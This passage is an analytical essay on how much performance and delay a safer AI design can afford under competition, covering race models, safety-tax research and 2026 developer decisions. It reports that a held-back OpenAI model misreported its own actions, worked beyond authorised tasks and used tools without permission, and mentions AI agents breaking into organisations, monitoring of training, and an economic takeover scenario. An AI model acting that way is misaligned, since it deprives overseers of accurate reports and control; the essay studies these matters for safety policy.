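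Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who connect their own software to an AI model can switch suppliers easily. But they have a reason to switch only if the safe model is worse at something they care about. A safe system for accountants can be much worse than its rival at writing poetry, as long as it matches the rival's error rate on the work its customers pay for.

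This standard fits a scenario that Kokotajlo calls a gradual economic takeover. Over several decades, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy, and the most popular designs determine which values shape the future. A design's popularity depends mainly on its cost and performance, and little on when it first appeared.

Some safe systems do not need to win customers. Leike's example is an AI system that does alignment research for the company that built it. If, without a safety tax, this research cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to only 11%. Leike thinks a tenfold or even a hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable here, although delays would still matter because alignment research has to keep up with more capable AI.

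### Systems that learn from their customers

If a system keeps learning after its release, its customers bear its early errors. If a hospital signs a contract for the whole run and every error does equal harm, it should choose the system with the fewest total errors. The safe learner therefore needs cumulative parity, meaning that its total errors may exceed the unsafe learner's only by as many as the hospital will tolerate.

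Customers who can leave at any time create a harder problem, because a learner that loses customers also loses the data it needs to improve. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two firms that face the same bandit problem. Users arrive one at a time and pick a firm, and each firm learns only from its own users. In the simulations, each user picks the firm whose last 100 users did better on average.

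One firm is greedy and always offers whatever has looked best so far. The other explores using Thompson sampling, a standard method that also tries options that might turn out to be better. Explorers do better in the long run if there is no competition. But when the options varied widely in quality and each firm had served only 20 users before the competition began, the explorer attracted 31% of the next 2,000 users. In at least half of the runs, all 2,000 chose the same firm. When each firm had served 250 users beforehand, the explorer's share rose to 72%.

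Aridor and colleagues call this loss of users and data a "death spiral". Learner D from the earlier example would fall into one if each learner improved only with its own customers, ignoring chance. Everybody chooses D at first, because it errs 5% of the time and the rival 10%. After 5,000 customers, D enters its bad patch and errs 15% of the time. Everybody moves to the rival, which still errs 10% of the time but soon improves to 1%. D needs another 5,000 customers to get past its bad patch but never gets them. When both learners face the same cases, D has cumulative parity and final error parity, but here it loses the whole market because it lacks curve parity.

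Even matching the rival's whole learning curve may not be enough, because the curves compare averages. Suppose the rival errs 5% of the time in nine cities out of ten and 50% of the time in the tenth, while the safe system errs 6% of the time everywhere. The safe system's average is better, at 6% against 9.5%, but customers in nine cities prefer the rival. Aridor and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations, where average performance over time did not reliably predict which firm would win. The share of runs in which one firm had the better reputation explained the results better.

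These results depend on how quickly customers react. When one user in ten chose a firm at random, the explorer's share rose from 43% after 2,000 users to 76% after 10,000, because it always had some users to learn from. A head start of 200 rounds before a greedy competitor arrived also helped the explorer, which kept 88% of the later users. Developers who can let a safe system make its initial mistakes before release therefore need to worry much less about the early part of its learning curve.

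The model leaves out prices, and neither of its algorithms represents a safe or an unsafe AI system. A cautious learner that avoids untested options resembles the greedy firm, so its caution could attract customers at the start. But if it keeps customers waiting while it asks for help, they may leave for the same reason they left the explorer.

### Growth that compounds

The last kind of competition is between groups that reinvest what they earn. If a group grows at a rate *g* per year, starting *d* years late leaves it smaller than a punctual rival by a factor of

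$$(1+g)^d$$

If two groups grow at the same constant rate and one starts later, the ratio of their sizes stays the same however long they grow. At 30% a year, a group that starts one year late is always 77% of its rival's size.

A permanently lower growth rate is much worse in the end. If the two groups start at the same size, and the safe group grows at 28% a year while its rival grows at 30%, the safe group will be (1.28/1.30)ᵗ times its rival's size after *t* years. That is 77% after 17 years, half after about 45 years and 21% after a century.

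Suppose, similarly, that each error shrinks a group by 0.01%. If the two groups are otherwise alike and the safe one makes *E* more errors, it will be 0.9999ᴱ times as large as its rival. The timing of the errors doesn't matter, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product. This competition therefore requires cumulative parity with a fixed allowance for extra errors, and the size of that allowance determines the smallest share the safe group can end up with.

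Over a long enough period, even a tiny difference in final error rate reduces a group's size relative to its rival's more than a very slow start does. Learner A made 8,100 more errors than its rival early on and no extra errors after that, so its group would stay at 44% of the rival's size permanently. Learner B errs only 0.09 percentage points more often than its rival in the long run, but after 100 million decisions it has made 89,100 more errors, and its group is about 7,400 times smaller than the rival's.

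Kokotajlo has a related worry about any plan in which aligned AI competes with unaligned AI. At least one unaligned system will cut ethical corners that the aligned ones won't, and given enough time, small advantages in cost or performance will outweigh luck. He thinks the gains from cutting corners are plausibly small, in which case they matter only under extremely intense competition. He suggests the best case may be a moderate race, slow enough for people to align their systems but too short for small advantages to add up.

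A fixed delay is tolerable only while growth is steady. A group that is a year late is 1.3 times smaller than its competitors if growth is 30% a year, but four times smaller if growth is 300%. If growth keeps accelerating, the competition becomes a race to reach a threshold first.

### Copying the rival's mistakes

In all four kinds of competition, the safe system can win by making fewer mistakes than its rival, or different ones. In a few situations, though, copying the rival's mistakes might seem necessary.

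Some mistakes provide information, so an unsafe system that tries everything will discover things that a cautious system doesn't know. For example, someone guessing the code of a lock has to try wrong codes, but can try them in any order. Two learners that use different orders need the same number of attempts on average, so neither falls behind. If the safe learner can see its rival's failed attempts, it can skip those codes and needs fewer attempts of its own.

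As with the warehouse robot's new ramp, a safe learner may be able to get the information without making the mistake, for example by watching the rival. If it can get the information only by risking a catastrophe, it must do without it and may fall behind. Requiring the safe learner to make the same mistake would remove the reason for building a safe system.

A better argument for copying comes from sailing. The leader in a two-boat race often copies each turn the other boat makes, even one that might be bad, because a mistake that both boats make does not change the distance between them. Copying can protect a learner's lead in the same way. Suppose that two learners each have a 10% error rate on the last 1,000 cases of a contest, and that the safe learner starts ten errors ahead. It has about a 22% chance of finishing behind if their errors are independent, and no chance if it makes exactly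 the same mistakes as its rival.

But copying the rival helps only a learner that is already ahead, and a learner that makes mistakes only when the rival does would keep its lead at least as well. Copying a fatal mistake would also leave the safe learner no better off than the rival.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies an argument about board games to AI. In some board games, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Christiano considers the assumption that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much "flexible influence".

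The humans in this argument need to match the influence the rival gains, so they have no reason to copy moves that gain it nothing. They might still copy its mistakes if they did not understand its strategy well enough to recognize them.

Wei Dai doubted that users would understand a subtle strategy well enough to steal it. He counted this as one kind of human mistake, and argued that an AI system that respects its users' mistakes would do much worse than one that pursued their real goals with superhuman skill. Christiano replied that users would not have to choose the strategy themselves. They would want their AI to gain influence and leave them in control of it, and the AI would have learned from an even smarter system which resources were worth having. Dai thought this reply relied on a much broader idea of users' short-term preferences than the one Christiano used when he argued that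 such systems were safe.

They also disagreed about how much a one-time advantage for an unaligned AI matters. Christiano said that the AI may gain such an advantage if people care less about the distant future than it does, but that this doesn't change the basic dynamics. Dai answered that humanity could still lose much of the potential value of the universe as a result. In the growth example, Christiano treats a constant factor as tolerable, while Dai wants to know how big it is.

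### Objections to the premises

Some critics think that competition already punishes unsafe systems. A developer whose system harms customers may lose them and have to pay damages. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given developers powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. OpenAI's early experience supports this argument. According to Leike, human evaluators on average preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to the original, even when InstructGPT was more than 100 times smaller. But that comparison leaves out content restrictions and other safety measures, which may make a model less useful.

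If accidents cost an unsafe rival money, through lost customers or lawsuits, a safe system has to match only the advantage that remains after those losses. This makes the standard easier to meet, especially early in learning. But customers punish only the harm they notice and care about, and some of the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 did not notice. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a system with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $1 billion of it. Market pressure and lawsuits are therefore weakest against the disasters the argument is about.

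A second objection is that governments can ban the unsafe option. According to the EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax, Christiano distinguishes reducing the tax from getting people to accept it, either by persuading them individually or by helping them to coordinate. If everybody obeys a ban, a safe system competes only with other permitted systems, which have a similar tax, so even a large gap between it and the banned system would be tolerable.

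But such a ban needs enforcement, and a large gap between safe and unsafe designs makes breaking it more profitable. So a competitive safe design is useful even if governments regulate, because fewer developers will be tempted to cheat. The rules also have to cover training, because a test of finished products would not catch a developer whose system did its damage earlier.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) questions whether racing is in an AI developer's own interest. She compares developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that people are racing does not show that going fast is their best selfish strategy, because that depends on what the rewards are.

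The premises predict what people will do, not what would be wise, so this objection does not refute the argument. Developers who are wrong to race can still cause a disaster. But somebody may be able to persuade them to slow down, and then a safe design would not have to be as competitive. Grace says the distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on coordination.

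In an earlier essay for Time, Grace wrote that whether rushing is a good idea depends on how much safety a developer gains by going slower, how much one developer's precautions protect everyone, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, how much the danger grows as others speed up, and how those others respond. She also noted that the stakes differ from person to person. Most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the companies' researchers and investors may care a great deal.

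### How many competitors there are and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models some of these factors. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

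Suppose two evenly matched teams each use a design with *s* = 0.9, and switching to *s* = 0.6 would raise one team's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If *e* is 0.5, that team's expected payoff is 0.675 if it keeps the safer design and 0.57 if it switches, so Grace is right that rushing would be a mistake. If *e* is 1, the expected payoffs are 0.45 and 0.48, so the team does better by rushing.

Because a team's safety level is also the amount it subtracts from its score, the level that teams choose in equilibrium shows how large a handicap they will tolerate. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, that level is

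$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. A small cut ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. In equilibrium, the gain ε*se*/μ equals the loss ε/*n*. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

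If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. A weak team therefore takes more risks than a strong one.

If everybody knows everybody's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be about its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to

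$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.6. Hubinger's idea of training competitiveness is similar, since it asks how much safety a team can afford without losing its lead.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

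| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

Two teams with no information will accept the full handicap of a completely safe design, while ten such teams will accept only a fifth of it. Information makes the race more dangerous in every row, mainly because teams learn when they are weak or nearly level.

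Adding teams does not always increase the risk. If capability matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 4) and each team knows only its own capability, the probability of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model describes a race to a threshold in which each team has a single score instead of a learning curve, so it can't show how much early error customers would tolerate. Its exact percentages also depend on assuming that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ.

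Later work qualifies the result about information. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and harder when they learn that they are close. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. In such a race, a safe design can stay competitive only if its handicap is small, just as the explorer in the bandit model could make few early errors and stay competitive when every user chose the firm with the better record.

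A safe design can lag further behind an unsafe one if its developers are already ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader.

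## How much delay and lost performance developers have accepted

The third premise in the argument from competitive pressure is the prediction that people will abandon a safe design if it performs much worse than an unsafe one. Developers have already given up some performance, money and time to make language models safer, so we can look at how they and their customers have behaved. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

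### What safety training does to a model's abilities

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) pleased its human evaluators, but a model can please evaluators and still lose other skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of these losses. They found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. The best of the several remedies they compared was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, but a slight loss remained.

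Researchers found larger losses in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined models trained first to reason and then to be safe. The first stage improved their reasoning but made them less safe. Training on refusals then made them safer again, but it lowered accuracy on reasoning tests by 15.16 percentage points for DeepSeek-32B and 14.64 for LIMO.

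The paper conjectures that a model loses less accuracy if its safety examples resemble its own writing. One test was DeepSeek-32B, for which a second set of safety examples came from a related DeepSeek model. But those examples also reduced its harmful answers less than they reduced other models', so the tradeoff between safety and accuracy remained.

Newer methods try to avoid the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while the model learns to be safe. It also cites evidence that safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning do less damage. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects training examples of moderate difficulty and defines the cost it is trying to remove. If *J*(θ₀) is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and *J*(θ) its performance afterwards, then

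$$\text{safety tax} = J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)$$

or zero if the model did not get worse.

This definition tests whether final error rates match, and the figures in *Safety Tax* come from the same kind of comparison. So a method that needed ten times as much safety training to avoid any loss would still have a tax of zero. The baseline is also easier to match than a real unsafe rival, because developers who skipped safety training could have used that computing time to make their model more capable.

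Comparing end points also doesn't show when the loss happens. Suppose reasoning training takes 10,000 steps and safety training another 500. For the first 10,000 steps, the safe model and the unsafe one are the same model, so they have the same learning curve and make the same mistakes. The safe model falls behind only in the last 500 steps, so it meets even the strictest standard for 95% of the run but fails the loosest one at the end.

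Such a model is no safer than its rival for most of its training. This is harmless if its mistakes stay inside the training environment, but in 2026 they did not always stay there.

### Safeguards during training

OpenAI responded to that year's incidents by moving some safety work to earlier in training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages when it trains its most capable models. These safeguards could affect the whole learning curve. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to train a second model without them, which would be expensive and, if the safeguards are necessary, dangerous.

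OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the computation being monitored, although this varies a lot between workloads. Automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity every time it generates a token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts human staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

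If all the computation in a training run needed this much monitoring, the safe system would need 1.2 times as much compute as its rival. With effective compute growing 50-fold a year, that would delay the safe system by about 17 days. If OpenAI had to rely only on the threefold yearly growth in its compute spending, the delay would be two months.

Jan Leike suggested that even a 10% performance tax that customers bear on every request might be prohibitive in a competitive market. OpenAI's estimated overhead is twice that, but it applies to training and evaluation, so the company can spread it over all the use of its finished models.

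OpenAI's two-week pause in training probably mattered more, and the company had other delays. In August, its largest planned run was still on hold, and many experiments with an upcoming model called Astra could not resume until staff moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A pause adds a flat stretch to a learning curve plotted against time but doesn't change one plotted against data. A two-week pause delays a system about as much as needing 16% more effective compute would.

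OpenAI's rules also required some of this caution. Its *Preparedness Framework* says that if a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, the company needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on August 7 that it could not rule out this level for Astra's hacking ability and would slow the model's development. By September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra later that month, with stronger safeguards.

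### The model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra was due to follow in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release the model as planned. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

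吕 (2026) reports in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* that the model had become worse on two safety tests. The model did not always describe its own actions accurately. It also sometimes kept working beyond the task a user had authorised, and tried to use outside tools without clear permission.

This is about as close as events have come to directly testing the third premise. OpenAI had built a more capable but less safe system and kept selling the less capable one. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most two months longer for an improved model than OpenAI had planned. A safe design that needed 1.9 times as much effective compute as its rival would be delayed by about the same amount.

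OpenAI did not give up much by waiting, though, because its new product, GPT-6 Astra, had been on sale for less than a month. The held-back model's two faults, misreporting its work and exceeding its instructions, would also have annoyed many customers, so OpenAI may have held it back partly for commercial reasons. Developers face a harder choice when an unsafe system does exactly what its customers want.

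Politics may have played a part too. Beaumont notes that OpenAI made its announcement the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies were under pressure to take responsibility for misuse of their models. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and to have officials approve access customer by customer. A company that expects the government to intervene gives up less by delaying voluntarily.

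OpenAI's competitor Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI's decision became public. 吕 reports that the model cost the same per token as its predecessor, and that Anthropic said it was at least 30% faster and up to 30% cheaper per task. It also had protections against hacking that Anthropic had previously used only for its stronger models. So a developer can add at least some safeguards while cutting its customers' costs.

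OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*. The post, published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. According to the summary, OpenAI also argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and that shared rules would help. The claim about the pause is plausible, but it also supports OpenAI's case for rules that would bind its competitors.

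### A promise that depends on competitors

Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the first version, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

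Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives the reasoning in more detail. The overall risk depends on all developers, so if one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The cautious developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do, such as keeping its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

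An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has a significant lead in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay if it has to.
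- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it will not necessarily delay.

The first promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leading team can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. None of the three promises covers a close competitor that neglects safety, which is the situation behind the argument from competitive pressure. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the list does not cover, but it does not promise to pause.

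The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that appear to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic defines "competitive" as within a factor of five. That is far looser than the 10% overhead Christiano aimed for, although Anthropic is comparing AI with human staff, not a safe AI with an unsafe one.

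The rewritten policy is weaker evidence for the third premise than it may seem. Anthropic says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew a safety commitment because it *expected* that keeping it would become too great a disadvantage, not because it had already lost customers or fallen behind. Its explanation also calls for some caution, because the change suits a company that wants to keep selling new models.

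Later events fit the explanation only partly. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. But Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training after the break-ins later in 2026, and no regulation required either pause. Both companies could evidently tolerate a delay of a few weeks, but these events give no evidence about whether they would accept a delay of a year.

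### Developers who are always behind

Some developers of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, have been behind the leaders for years. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes Llama 2, from 2023, as the first open model to approach the frontier, and later open models have remained behind the frontier. These models show whether a product can survive while it is months out of date, although they are not safe designs.

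Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay in days. He compared the date a model's weights became public with the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on the same index.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

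A model's lag is smallest at release, because the model stays the same while time passes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, when it was still the best open-weight model. Raschka points out that the true gap may also be larger, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Other estimates are somewhat higher. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. If so, customers who bring their own problems may notice a longer lag than the one measured on public questions.

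A three-month lag is substantial. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, a safe design that needs 2.7 times as much as its rival would arrive about 93 days later. If customers tolerate that delay in open-weight models, they might tolerate it in a safe design too.

How much the lag matters depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as the best open model can. If the closed model can complete 12-hour tasks, the open one can complete about seven-hour tasks. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks under eight hours, and that open models can handle longer ones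 about four months after closed models.

According to Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open models, many people, including its author, still pay for the best closed model. But once an open model can do a task, using it can be far cheaper. Open models never finish catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. On this account, a lagging product loses the most demanding work but keeps some of the rest, which is a milder outcome than the premise's prediction that customers will abandon it.

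Price makes this comparison hard to apply to safety, because people who accept a delay in return for a discount may not accept one at a higher price. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on one index at 60% of the price, so its users got a discount for accepting an older level of ability. A safe design may well cost more than its rival. If the leading product costs $100 and an open model costs $60, a safe design with a 20% overhead would cost $120, twice as much as the open model, even if it was equally far behind.

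A second complication is that some users want to own their model and could not get what they need by renting one. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Such a user might stay with an open model however far behind it fell. Mozilla also campaigns for open technology, so it has an interest in presenting open models as good enough.

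All of this evidence concerns finished models and their release dates, so it is relevant to final error parity and to how late a safe system can arrive. It does not show whether customers would accept extra mistakes from a system that is still learning while in use, which is when cumulative parity and curve parity matter.

A cleaner test would follow the customers of two closed products with similar prices after one fell behind because its developer took more care. The weeks after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra came fairly close, since OpenAI's customers could easily have switched to Anthropic. But Anthropic's new model was also faster and cheaper per task than the one it replaced, so a count of the customers who switched would not show how many left because of the delay.
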